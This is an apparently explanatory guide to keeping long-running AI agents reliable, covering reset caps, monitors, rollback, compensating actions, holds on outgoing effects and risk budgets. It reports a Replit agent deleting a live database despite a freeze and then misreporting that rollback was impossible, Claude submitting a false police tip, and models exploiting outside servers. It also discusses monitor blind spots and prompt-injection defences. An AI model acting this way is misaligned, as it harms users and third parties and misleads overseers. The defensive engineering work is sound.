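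The run-length formula gives a rough idea of when notes are worth the risk. In the earlier example, a reset took up ten steps of work, the best cap was 100 steps and the loss was 0.20 per step. If an agent without notes needs 40 steps to find its place, the best cap rises to 200 steps and the loss doubles to 0.40 per step.

Suppose the harness keeps the notes and the 100-step cap, but one deviation in ten gets into the notes and survives every later reset. Over a 2,000-step job, the agent would spend about 9% of its steps following such a deviation, and the total loss would be about 0.37. Keeping the notes would still be slightly better than discarding them. The two policies are equal when about one deviation in eight gets into the notes, and above that rate the operator should discard the notes or find a safer way to write them.

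The threshold depends on the length of the job, because an error in the notes does harm until the job ends. It is also calculated as if every deviating step did equal harm, so discarding the notes would be justified much sooner if a deviating agent could email customers. An operator can estimate the share by reading the notes left by past runs that deviated.

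## Effects outside the agent that rollback cannot reverse

Resetting or rolling back the agent's context, files and notes does not remove the email sent at step 960 of the migration from customers' inboxes. Engineers of fault-tolerant computers have worked on this problem for decades, and they mainly guard against it before a message leaves the system.

### Output commit

A printer cannot unprint a character, and a cash machine cannot recover money it has paid out. Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues give both examples in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, which models the outside world as a participant that never rolls back or takes part in recovery.

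Suppose a bank's computer approves a withdrawal, the cash machine pays out, and the computer crashes before saving the new balance. It restarts from its last checkpoint with the old balance, so the customer has the cash and still has the money in the account. Engineers call this the output commit problem. To prevent it, the system must ensure that it can recover the state behind any output after a crash before it releases that output. It can save a checkpoint first, or log the events since the last checkpoint so that it can replay them. Either method delays each output and can slow the system's other work.

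The survey covers systems in which a failed process simply stops, so an output is safe to release once the system can recover the state that produced it. The harness can save the migration agent's state at step 959, which satisfies output commit in the original sense, but the email is still wrong. An agent's output would have to wait until the state that produced it was saved and known to be sound, and the operator learns whether it was sound only after the monitor has had time to raise an alarm.

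When the harness rolls the agent back to step 900 after the email has gone, it also removes the record of the email from the agent's context. If a customer replies to ask why the company is moving a closed account, the agent has nothing to connect the reply to. Elnozahy and colleagues count a recovery as correct only if the system's internal state is consistent with what outsiders saw it do before the failure. By that standard, restoring the context and files at step 900 is not a complete recovery.

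### Sagas and compensation

Some jobs cannot hold back their effects until they finish. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) examines database jobs that run for hours or days. A database normally treats a job as one transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all, and usually locks the records involved until the job finishes. During a long job, everyone else who needs those records has to wait.

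Their solution was to split the job into a saga, a series of short transactions $T_1, T_2, \dots, T_n$ that each take effect immediately. Each $T_i$ comes with a compensating transaction $C_i$, and the database guarantees that one of two sequences happens:

$$T_1, T_2, \dots, T_n \qquad \text{or} \qquad T_1, \dots, T_j, C_j, \dots, C_2, C_1$$

Either the whole job finishes, or the system compensates for the completed steps, latest first.

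Compensation reverses a saga's own change while keeping later changes made by others. Suppose a flight has 40 reservations when a saga adds one, and other customers then add three more, making 44. If the saga fails, the compensation subtracts one, leaving 43. Restoring the old value of 40 would erase three valid reservations.

*A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* points out that compensating for an action may also leave things different from how they would have been if the action had never happened. If an agent pays a supplier $500 twice, the supplier can refund the second payment, and the company has lost little more than a fee and the use of the money for a few days. But if a salary payment bounced during those days because the account was short, the refund does not undo that.

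A disclosed secret is hard to compensate for. If the agent publishes customers' medical details, deleting the page prevents new readers from seeing them there but does nothing about people who have already read or copied them. If the agent leaks a password, the company can limit the damage by changing it, but cannot undo whatever someone did with the old one in the meantime.

A saga can also roll back only partway. If the program has saved its state after $T_1$, the system can run $T_1, T_2, C_2, T_2, T_3$ and so on, compensating only for the work since that point and then continuing. An agent harness could similarly return the context and files to step 900, compensate for each outside effect since then in reverse order, and let the agent resume.

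To compensate for an action after a rollback, the harness has to record how to do so when the action happens. A refund, for example, needs the payment's reference number, which may exist only in the context that the rollback discards. In Garcia-Molina and Salem's design, the program specifies the compensation and its inputs as each transaction ends, and the system logs them.

Compensations can fail too. Garcia-Molina and Salem consider a compensating program with a bug that causes the same error on every run. They suggest keeping an alternative version or having a person repair the program, and they call manual repair inelegant but practical. An agent's compensations will probably need human intervention more often because they depend on third parties. A supplier may refuse the refund, or a customer may never open the correction.

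### Classes of reversibility

An operator can decide in advance how reversible each kind of action is. Zhai and colleagues divide agents' actions into four classes. Actions they call idempotent, such as reading a file, change nothing in the world. A reversible action has an exact inverse, a compensable one has only an acceptable remedy, and an irreversible one has no remedy at a reasonable cost.

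*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts actions into five classes, from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible). R1, exact restoration, requires that a full record of the earlier state exists, that the agent can write it back without another person's help, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the change. R2 covers actions with a known remedy at a bounded cost, and R3 covers those that need a person, an outside process or unlimited effort to repair.

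Here is how four common actions fare under the two sets of definitions:

| Action | Zhai and colleagues | Waghmare and Sufi |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a file | Reversible with a backup, irreversible without one | R1 if the agent can restore a saved copy, R3 if a person has to, R4 if no copy exists |
| Sending a customer an email | Compensable, by sending a correction | R4 |
| Making a payment | Compensable while a refund is possible, irreversible once it is final | R2 if a refund settles the matter at a known cost, otherwise R3 or R4 |
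| Revealing private data | Irreversible | R4 |

The two schemes differ most on email. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can later delete the stored message. That is the safer rule for deciding what an agent may do on its own, because the harness may be unable to detect what an email reveals until after it is sent. Zhai and colleagues' classification of email is more useful afterwards, when the operator has to choose between sending a correction and doing nothing. Neither scheme measures harm; for example, a duplicate notice and a leaked medical file can both be R4.

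The file and payment rows also show that a tool's name is rarely enough to determine its class. Waghmare and Sufi published draft labels for 536 tools that agents can call. Of the 203 that change something, they put 115 in R4. Sufi then reviewed 148 of the labels, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. After the review, 75 ratings matched the draft and 67 were more severe. An operator should treat such a list as a starting point and check the labels for the tools that could do the most damage.

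Zhai and colleagues also use their classes to decide how far to roll back when a user changes their mind during a task. The harness finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions, returns the context to just before it, and compensates for everything after that point. They tested this rule on simulated tasks of 12 to 15 steps, such as planning an event, and another model scored the results from 1 to 5. The rule scored 3.07 and discarded an average of 0.8 completed steps. Undoing everything and restarting discarded an average of 11.4 steps and scored 3.17, which was not significantly different. Agents that had the new instructions from the beginning scored 3.79, so neither method fully made up for the earlier actions.

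The same rule would give the wrong restore point after a deviation. In the migration example, the earliest conflicting action without an exact inverse is the email at step 960, so the harness would return the context to step 959. The agent would still believe that archived records were in scope, because the misreading happened at step 910. Unlike the context from before a user's change of mind, which was right at the time, this context was already wrong. The operator therefore has to restore the context from before the onset of the deviation and compensate for every outside effect since then.

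### How a rollback can repeat an action

Suppose the migration agent had correctly emailed 40 current customers at step 905. A rollback to step 900 removes the record of those emails from the agent's context, so it will probably email the customers again. By correcting the deviation, the operator would have caused a new mistake for customers the deviation had not affected.

Ordinary software has a standard protection against duplicate payments. A program attaches a unique reference to each payment request, and if it retries after a crash, it sends an identical request. The bank recognises the reference and ignores the duplicate. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ACRFence* that a language model doesn't reliably produce the same request twice. Even with randomness turned off, tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change its output. After a rollback, the agent may write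 a new reference, and the bank then accepts the request as a new payment.

Zheng and colleagues tested whether an agent repeats an irreversible action after being restored to a checkpoint saved just before that action. They used Claude Code with the model Qwen3-32B and simulated services, including a bank that detected duplicates by their reference. The agent repeated the action in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten trials without a checkpoint. The researchers mainly present this as a security weakness that someone could exploit by forcing a restore, but an accidental crash has the same effect.

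The ten-out-of-ten result is less surprising because the reference was a random identifier generated after the checkpoint, so the agent generated a different one after each rollback. A harness could prevent many such duplicates by deriving the reference from something a rollback doesn't change, such as an invoice number. This would not prevent duplicate emails, because mail systems deliver both messages.

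Zheng and colleagues surveyed 12 widely used agent frameworks, which are toolkits for building harnesses, and found reports of repeated or leftover effects in every one, at least 45 in total. CrewAI users reported a job that ran twice and sent its emails again, and n8n users reported repeated charges after retries. None of the 12 guarantees that an action happens exactly once. Most of the evidence comes from users' bug reports and forum posts, so it shows that the problem occurs in real software but not how often. Some of the reports also concern tools that ran twice without any rollback.

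Vendors warn about part of this. According to Zheng and colleagues, Google's documentation for its Agent Development Kit warns that rewinding a session cannot undo external side effects. UK AISI's guide likewise notes that Inspect's checkpoints do not cover them. A developer who reads only that rollback cannot unsend an email may not realise that the restored agent could send another.

The remedy that Zheng and colleagues propose is a log of released effects that survives every rollback. After a restore, a small model compares each new irreversible request with the log. It ignores details that normally vary, such as times and reference numbers, and looks at what the request would do:

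1. If the request repeats a logged action, the harness does not carry it out and gives the agent the recorded response.
2. If the request differs in substance, for example in its recipient, the harness blocks it and shows the agent the log. The request can proceed only as an explicit new branch of the work.
3. If the request would reuse an approval that was valid only once, the harness warns the agent before the attempt.

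The third rule matters because a restored context can contain an approval the agent has already used. In the tests, a receiving service that kept a list of used approvals rejected every attempt to reuse one.

This design suits agents because it lets the restored agent deliberately act differently, which is often the reason for the rollback. But Zheng and colleagues have not implemented it, and the comparing model will make mistakes. If it mistakes a genuine second $500 payment for a repeat, the second payment is not sent, but the agent's context records it as successful. A harness can reduce that risk by also showing the restored agent the logged effects, but it should leave out the old reasoning around them, which may contain the deviation.

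### How a rollback can erase other people's work

Restoring a shared file can also erase other people's work. In experiments by Waghmare and Sufi, an agent edited a text file and a colleague then edited a different paragraph. Copying back the saved file removed both edits in all four versions of the test, while merging removed only the agent's edit. When both edits were on the same line, the merging method left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

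The result was worse with Git, the software most programmers use to record changes to code. After the agent recorded a change and a colleague then recorded another, a standard undo command removed the colleague's change from the project's history and left the agent's in place. In a third test, deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row someone else had added to it. The database then matched its original state exactly, so a check that compared only the two states would have reported a perfect recovery.

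The migration has the same weakness. Its checkpoints include both databases, so if the company's staff update customer records while the agent works, returning the databases to step 900 erases every update they made after that step. The company can avoid this by giving the agent private copies until the job is done. If that is impractical, the harness can undo the agent's changes one at a time, as a saga does with seats on a flight, and ask a person about any record that someone else has changed since the agent did.

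### A deleted database and a false police tip

An agent can be unreliable in handling its effects on outside systems. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, even though he had told it to freeze all changes. By Lemkin's account, the agent then told him that a rollback could not restore the data, but he tried one and it worked.

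If the user had believed the agent, he might have rebuilt by hand a database that he could restore directly. It would be worse if an agent wrongly assumed that a backup existed and deleted the only copy. Whether an action is reversible depends on facts about backups and permissions that may not be in the agent's context. The harness should therefore check the operator's records, and the operator should test the recovery before relying on it.

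In the second incident, nobody noticed the effect for weeks. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that on July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was running an automated test for Anthropic in which it invented and performed example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page concerned an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model submitted a tip, writing that it might have information and recalled seeing someone who matched the description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's report, the website contained no description of the killer.

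Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in anywhere, open accounts, give out personal data, buy anything or make destructive submissions. But Anthropic said "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". A monitor that only compared actions with this list would have allowed the tip. Waghmare and Sufi's rule would have stopped it, because a form sent to the police delivers content to outsiders and is therefore R4.

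The tip did little damage because the police website's filter marked it as spam before any detective saw it, as Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reported. The only compensation available was to tell the police that the tip was false, and Anthropic could not do that until it learned of the tip. It notified them on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), 81 days after the submission. A detective who received the tip might have spent those weeks investigating it. Compensation usually becomes less effective with time, so a long delay in detection does harm even when a remedy exists.

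Anthropic's report covered other unintended actions, including models that exploited software flaws on outside servers. The company responded by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". That is a reasonable way to prevent outside effects during an evaluation, but a company whose agents have to deal with customers needs a less drastic method.

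### Holding effects until an alarm has had time to arrive

The harness can hold an outgoing email in an outbox for a set number of steps while the agent carries on. During that time, the email is only a file that rollback can restore. If the monitor raises an alarm before the email is sent, the harness freezes the outbox and the operator can delete the message.

The hold needed depends on when the alarm comes. Let $D$ be the detection delay, $e$ the number of steps between the onset and the harmful action, and $H$ the length of the hold. The alarm comes in time if

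$$H > D - e$$

In the migration example, $D$ is 60 and the email came 50 steps after the onset, so any hold of more than 10 steps would have stopped it. If the agent had sent the email at the onset, the hold would have had to exceed 60 steps, or 20 minutes at 20 seconds a step.

A somewhat longer hold also prevents duplicates. With checkpoints every $C$ steps, the newest clean checkpoint is at most $C$ steps before the onset. A hold of $D + C$ steps, which is 110 steps or about 37 minutes in the example, therefore keeps every message written since that checkpoint in the outbox when the alarm comes. The harness can then roll back the outbox together with the context and files. It would delete the wrong email from step 960 and the correct ones from step 905, and the restored agent would write the correct ones again, so customers would receive each of them once. This is a stricter form of output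 commit, because each message waits until there has been time to detect a fault in its checkpoint.

Real detection delays vary. If they average 60 steps but follow an exponential distribution, a 60-step hold releases 37% of the harmful messages sent at the onset. Reducing that to 5% takes a hold of about 180 steps, or an hour. A faster monitor allows a shorter hold. If the monitor never detects the deviation, or nobody monitors the run, a hold only delays the harmful message. A hold of several hours would have made no difference to the police tip.

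A related safeguard is to check an action before it runs. Anthropic now has a classifier that looks for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Such a check adds almost no delay, but it can use only what has happened so far, while a monitor can also use what the agent does next during a hold. The migration monitor raised its alarm only after ten more steps, so a check at step 960 might well have approved the email.

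Refusing every action that cannot be undone can make an agent much less useful. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built a gate that refuses such actions and tested it on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. It raised the average score in only eight of 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the six models did better on airline tasks, but on shop tasks Qwen3.5-27B's score fell from 0.38 to 0.17. This is likely because customers often ask for the actions the gate refuses. The score measures completed tasks, not prevented harm, so some refusals may have been worthwhile.

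Asking a person to approve each risky action avoids refusals but produces many prompts, whereas a hold needs a person only when there is an alarm. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to recorded runs of similar tasks and found that the harness would have produced 1,904 approval prompts in 1,209 harmless runs, about one for every five tool calls. At that rate, the 2,000-step migration would produce more than 400 prompts. Anthropic's testers became less likely to refuse dangerous commands as the number of prompts increased.

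Holding an effect delays the agent least when later work doesn't depend on it. The migration agent can keep copying records while a notice to customers waits. But if it has to ask a supplier five questions and needs each answer before it can continue, a 60-step hold on each question adds 100 minutes in total. The agent produces no new steps while it waits, so the monitor gets no new evidence, and the delay only gives a reviewer time to catch up. A held action can also go out of date. For example, a customer may close an account during the hold, so the harness should check the recipient again before it releases the email.

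Whether a hold is worthwhile depends on the kind of effect. Let $p$ be the chance that a given action is a harmful one, $s$ the share of harmful actions the hold would stop, $w$ the harm that remains after any compensation, and $\ell$ the cost of delaying one action. The operator should hold the action if

$$p\,s\,w > \ell$$

Suppose that one email in 1,000 is harmful, that holding emails before they are sent would stop 80% of the harmful ones, and that delaying a routine notice costs the company one cent. Holding is then worthwhile if a harmful email does more than $12.50 of damage, as one that reveals private data almost certainly would. Now suppose that payments have the same error rate, that the company can get a wrong payment back for a $15 fee, and that paying late costs ten cents in lost discounts. Holding would save an average of 1.2 cents per payment and cost ten, so the company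 should pay immediately and claim refunds for wrong payments. If the company can't recover a wrong payment, it loses the whole amount, and holding becomes worthwhile for any payment above $125.

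## Using a run-length cap and a monitor together

A hold on outgoing email helps only if the monitor raises an alarm while the email is waiting. A run-length cap needs no alarm, so it can end the deviations the monitor misses. The monitor ends the others much sooner than the cap would. The benefit of using both depends mainly on how many deviations the monitor misses.

### Comparing the rules on the same numbers

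The earlier cap calculation assumed that a deviation begins with probability $h = 0.001$ at each step, that each deviating step loses $d = 2$ steps of work, and that each reset takes $r = 10$ steps. The comparison here keeps those values and assumes that an alarm also takes ten steps, whether a person reviews it or the harness resets the agent. With the best cap, 100 steps, the agent loses 0.20 steps of work per step run.

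Now replace the cap with a monitor that catches every deviation after a delay of $D$ steps and raises $f$ false alarms per step. The loss per step is

$$L = hdD + (h + f)\,r$$

With $D = 10$ and $f = 0.005$, the loss is 0.08 per step, less than half the loss under the cap. False alarms account for 0.05 of it. The cap becomes the better rule if false alarms exceed about 0.017 per step (one every 59 steps) or if the delay exceeds about 70 steps. The formula gives a loss of about 0.05 per step for the CUSUM rules described earlier, but about 0.52 for raising an alarm at every flag.

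Real monitors miss some deviations. Suppose a quarter of deviations never trigger an alarm, and a person reviews every alarm and dismisses the false ones. A 2,000-step run then has a 39% chance of at least one undetected deviation, which lasts until the run ends. On average, the agent spends 21% of its steps in such deviations, and the total loss rises to about 0.50 per step, more than with a run-length cap alone.

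Adding a backstop cap of 200 steps fixes most of the problem. A missed deviation now lasts 100 steps on average, so the loss from missed deviations is 0.05 per step. Scheduled resets add another 0.05, and alarms and the deviations they catch add 0.07, bringing the total loss to about 0.17 per step.

The 200 steps come from the earlier square-root formula. If the monitor misses a share $m$ of deviations, only those last until the cap, so the cap faces a hazard of $mh$ instead of $h$:

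$$T^{*}_m = \sqrt{\frac{2r}{mhd}} = \frac{T^{*}}{\sqrt{m}}$$

A monitor that misses a share $m$ of deviations therefore lengthens the best cap by a factor of $1/\sqrt{m}$. Missing a quarter of them doubles the cap, and missing one in a hundred makes it ten times as long. Because of the square root, a rough estimate of $m$ is enough. If the monitor missed whole deviations at the rates plausible for Claude Code's auto mode, 9% to 30%, the best cap would be about 330 steps at the low rate and 180 at the high one.

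A monitor with the same delay and false-alarm rate that misses more than about 45% of deviations is not worth adding to a cap. It raises the total loss above the 0.20 of the cap alone, because the resets it triggers discard more work than the longer cap saves. This total excludes the compute the monitor uses.

If the harness resets the agent at every alarm without a review, false alarms help by ending deviations that the monitor missed. These resets come at random times, 200 steps apart on average. A missed deviation lasts about 200 steps, compared with 100 under a 200-step cap, but there is no loss from scheduled resets, so the total loss is again about 0.17. Cutting false alarms tenfold without catching more deviations would raise the loss to about 0.35, because most of the random resets would disappear. A harness may therefore need a cap after its monitor is made more precise.

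| Rule | Work lost per step run |
|---|---|
| Cap of 100 steps | 0.20 |
| Monitor that misses nothing | 0.08 |
| Monitor that misses a quarter, with false alarms dismissed | 0.50 |
| The same, plus a cap of 200 steps | 0.17 |
| Monitor that misses a quarter, with a reset at every alarm | 0.17 |
| The same, plus a cap of 200 steps since the last reset | 0.14 |

### What the numbers leave out

Like the earlier cap calculation, the comparison assumes that every deviating step does the same amount of harm. It therefore does not cover damage from a single irreversible action, which calls for a check or a hold instead.

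It also assumes that every reset works. If half of resets fail at random, the best backstop falls from 200 steps to about 115. If the deviation persists in the agent's notes and so survives every reset, a monitor that recognises it is still useful, because its alarm will return soon after the reset, which suggests that the cause lies outside the context.

The treatment of misses is the least realistic part. A monitor with an average miss rate of 25% may catch three kinds of deviation every time and always miss a fourth. For a job that produces only the fourth kind, $m$ is 1, and the operator needs the full 100-step cap.

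Anthropic found a similar pattern when it examined auto mode's misses. In most of them, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to a forced overwrite of the project's history. A reset would probably not help, because the same request goes back into the fresh context, where the agent and the classifier can both misread it again.

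A second monitor catches what the first one misses only if it makes different mistakes. When Shen and colleagues asked AI judges to find the first mistake in 57 transcripts, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra chose the same answer in 52, while GPT-5.5 and the older o3 agreed in only 21. An operator who uses two models from one family may be paying for a second monitor that gives nearly the same judgment as the first.

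### Checking on a schedule, resetting on a bad result

Operators who cannot monitor every step can check the agent at fixed intervals and reset it only if a check finds a deviation. If a check uses up two steps of work, the square-root rule puts the checks about 45 steps apart. The loss is then about 0.10 per step, half that of the best cap, because resets discard the agent's context only when something is wrong.

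This calculation assumes a perfect check. If each check has a one-in-four chance of missing a deviation, independently of earlier checks, the next check usually catches what was missed, and the loss rises only to about 0.13. If instead a quarter of deviations pass every check, the loss over a 2,000-step run is about 0.51. More frequent checks would not catch those deviations, so a run-length cap, longer than the interval between checks, is also needed.

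Checks may work better at meaningful points in the task than at equal intervals. In *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (Wei, Ni and colleagues, 2026), a small model operated a computer and a larger one was brought in when needed. One monitor checked for signs that the agent was stuck, such as repeated actions. Another detected milestones, at which the larger model checked the work so far and took over if it had gone wrong.

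They compared this with a larger-model check every three, five or seven steps, whichever did best. On OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, the two monitors together achieved 58.2% success at $0.05 per task, compared with 55.1% at $0.07 for the fixed interval. On WebArena, a set of much shorter website tasks, the figures were 58.8% at $0.21 and 52.5% at $0.24. The fixed-interval version also had no monitor for stuck agents, so the comparison changes two things at once. Still, each monitor helped by itself and the pair helped more, which suggests that they catch different failures.

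### Using the schedule to interpret an alarm

The same evidence can justify a reset late in a run but not early on. In *Deep reinforcement learning driven inspection and maintenance planning under incomplete information*, Andriotis and Papakonstantinou (2020) study structures whose condition engineers can observe only through imperfect inspections. Their method assigns a probability to each possible condition, updates these probabilities as time passes and inspections come in, and uses them to choose the next action.

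An agent harness could do the same with the probability that a deviation has begun. Without evidence, this probability rises by about 0.1 percentage points a step and reaches roughly 10% at step 100, where the best cap resets the agent. Suppose the operator keeps 10% as the limit and a spot check raises a flag that is six times as likely during a deviation as in normal work. At step 10, the flag lifts the probability from 1% to about 6%, so the agent can carry on, but at step 50 it lifts it from 5% to about 24%, so the harness should reset the agent.

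The controller in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* has a simpler rule of this kind. It does not act on its monitor's output until the agent has used a minimum share of its steps, because predictions from the opening steps are noisy. This delay suits a monitor that predicts failure but would be dangerous for one that detects destructive commands.

An alarm near the end of a scheduled stretch can sometimes wait. Maintenance engineers study this kind of decision in the theory of opportunistic maintenance. In *Condition based maintenance policies under imperfect maintenance at scheduled and unscheduled opportunities*, Drent, Kapodistria and Resing (2019) consider machines such as wind turbines that a crew visits on a fixed schedule. When a neighbouring turbine fails, the crew makes an unplanned visit and can service this one too, though this costs more than on a planned visit. If the turbine has a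 known defect, the best policy is to use the unplanned visit only when the next planned one is more than a certain time away.

A worked example based on turbine gearboxes had one planned visit a year and an average of four unplanned ones. Repairing gearboxes only at planned visits cost €20,301 a year, repairing them only at unplanned visits cost €10,368, and the best combination of the two cost €8,469. Waiting for every gearbox to fail would have cost €46,500.

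A planned reset can also be less disruptive for an agent, because the harness can prepare for it. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes coding agents that ran by themselves for tens of hours. With compaction alone, the agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. Resetting them every hour helped, though the account gives no figures for the improvement. Five minutes before each reset, the harness told the agent to update its memory files. Giving the same warning after an alarm could be a mistake, because a deviating agent might write the deviation into those files.

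Whether an alarm should wait depends on how likely it is to be real. Suppose the next scheduled reset is $w$ steps away and will happen anyway, and let $q$ be the chance that the alarm is real. Waiting loses $qdw$ on average, and an extra reset now loses $r$, so the harness should wait if

$$w < \frac{r}{qd}$$

With the monitor that catches every real problem, only one alarm in six is real, so the harness should wait for the scheduled reset if it is less than 30 steps away. If the alarm is certain to be real, the harness should wait only if the reset is less than five steps away. Waiting therefore suits low-confidence alarms about slow drift. If the agent might do something irreversible before the reset, the harness should pause it immediately.

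After an unplanned reset, the operator also has to decide whether to restart the cap's count. Drent and colleagues found that restarting the maintenance schedule saved money in some examples and raised costs in others. In the agent example with a reset at every alarm, restarting the count gives the loss of 0.14 in the table, while keeping the original timetable gives about 0.16. Restarting is better here because the model assumes that every reset works. After a dismissed alarm, the count should continue because the context hasn't been refreshed.

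### Caps counted in risky actions

An ordinary cap counts a step that reads a file the same as a step that emails a customer, but an operator can instead count only the actions that could do harm. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a review of agents that manage computer networks, recommends separate budgets for tool calls, tokens, time and the risk of harmful changes. When a budget runs out, the agent must stop, ask a person or roll back.

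Such a cap can catch harm that checking each action separately would miss. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent with permission to restart a service. Each restart is allowed, but a long series of them keeps the service offline.

The system combines checks on each action with caps on totals. Some caps come from the user's request, such as a maximum of three emails. Others come from past runs of similar tasks. The system counts tokens, tool calls, and calls that change something or contact an outsider, then sets each cap so that 95% of normal runs stay below it. About one normal run in 20 will therefore exceed any given cap, so the response is mild. The harness holds the next call, prompts the agent to reconsider, and raises the cap by half.

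Du and colleagues switched these controls on one after another, which makes their experiment the closest to a direct test of a monitor combined with caps. They mostly tested prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material the agent will read. On a benchmark called AgentDyn, attacks succeeded in 53.7% of runs without a defence:

| Controls in place | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack |
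|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 55.1% |
| Checks of each action against the user's request | 22.4% | 59.4% |
| Plus caps stated in the request | 9.1% | 63.0% |
| Plus a list of permitted tools | 5.9% | 63.6% |
| Plus caps learned from past runs | 1.4% | 57.3% |

Caps stated by the user had almost no downside, while learned caps stopped more attacks but seem to have interrupted some good work. On telecom tasks from another benchmark, the learned caps stopped no further attacks. They are also better at stopping attacks than quiet drift. Attacked agents made more calls and used more tokens than usual, but an agent that copies archived records at its normal pace may stay below every cap for a long time. Since neither kind of cap resets the agent, the experiment did not test how well a reset works as a backstop.

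A cap on the number of actions counts a routine edit the same as a large payment. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) instead gives the whole run a budget of estimated risk. If a proposed step would exceed the remaining budget, the harness asks the model for another action. If the step would use up the budget exactly, the harness allows it and then ends the run. This is more precise than counting actions if the risk estimates are good, but if an action's risk is underestimated, the harness can allow it and deduct too little from the budget. A cap on emails sent avoids this problem because it relies on an exact count.

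A count of risky actions can still be a poor guide to when the agent needs a fresh context. Suppose each risky action during a deviation sets the work back four steps. The best cap is then about 224 steps (22 risky actions) when one step in ten is risky, and 100 steps (50 risky actions) when half are. No fixed number of steps or risky actions is right for both phases, because the deviation can also begin during harmless steps. Counting actions is useful mainly because it limits the worst case. If a person has to review the run after every 20 emails, an agent that deviates unnoticed can send at most 20 before someone looks.

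### From a reminder to a full stop

A reset is often too strong a response to a doubtful alarm. *DreamGuard* (2026) allows, holds or blocks each action, and it holds an action when the evidence is weak or risk has built up over several steps. *AgentTether* (2026) sets its alarm threshold by the type of action, with the most sensitivity to destructive commands and the least to information gathering. Its mildest response is to add a correction to the next tool result, which leaves the context intact.

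Experiments on reminders suggest that their content matters more than their timing. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) compared scheduled and triggered reminders in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*. Four models each played a student with ADHD, in a total of 1,200 conversations of 28 turns, while other model calls rated the symptoms after every four turns. Without reminders, the average symptom score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 as the models slipped out of character. Some conversations had three reminders at fixed points, and others had one whenever the score moved too far from its starting value.

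Triggered timing did no better overall than the fixed schedule. The trigger was not very selective, firing at four or five of its five opportunities in a typical conversation. Letting a monitor write a short instruction about what the model was getting wrong slowed the drift by 87%, compared with 22% to 38% for fixed texts. However, Leins and colleagues did not test such instructions on a fixed schedule, and the monitor worked from the same ratings that later measured its success, which probably exaggerates its effect. The study also measured staying in character, which is different from obeying a limit.

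*FIRE* (2026) reports a similar result for agents. When the harness interrupted an agent with its real policy text, the agent passed 17 of 28 attempts, compared with 11 without interruptions. It passed 10 when interrupted at the same kinds of event without the useful text. The numbers are small, but stopping an agent at the right moment did not appear to help by itself.

Timing matters more when an unnecessary intervention does harm. In *Adaptive Triggering for Bias Correction in LLM Reasoning* (2026), interventions at a fixed interval lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy on questions with a clear answer to 82.9%. Interventions triggered by evidence kept it at 90.1% and were 40% less frequent. But good timing does not always make a harmful intervention useful. In a question-answering test from *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026), rolling back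 an agent when a trained monitor predicted failure did about as well as rolling it back equally often without the monitor, and both did worse than leaving it alone. An operator can therefore schedule low-risk reminders and use the monitor's alarms only for stronger measures.

The running example shows when a reminder should come before a reset. Suppose a reminder takes one step and corrects half of all deviations, and the harness resets the agent if the alarm returns ten steps later. With the monitor that detects every deviation, the loss falls from 0.08 to about 0.04 per step, because most alarms are false and now waste very little work. But the deviations that the reminder doesn't correct last ten steps longer, so an immediate reset is better if each deviating step does more harm than losing about ten steps of work.

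If an action could do irreversible damage, the harness should block it before deciding whether to reset the agent. If the alarm returns soon after a reset, the harness should stop the agent and pass the case to a person, who can look for the cause in the notes, the files or the instructions.
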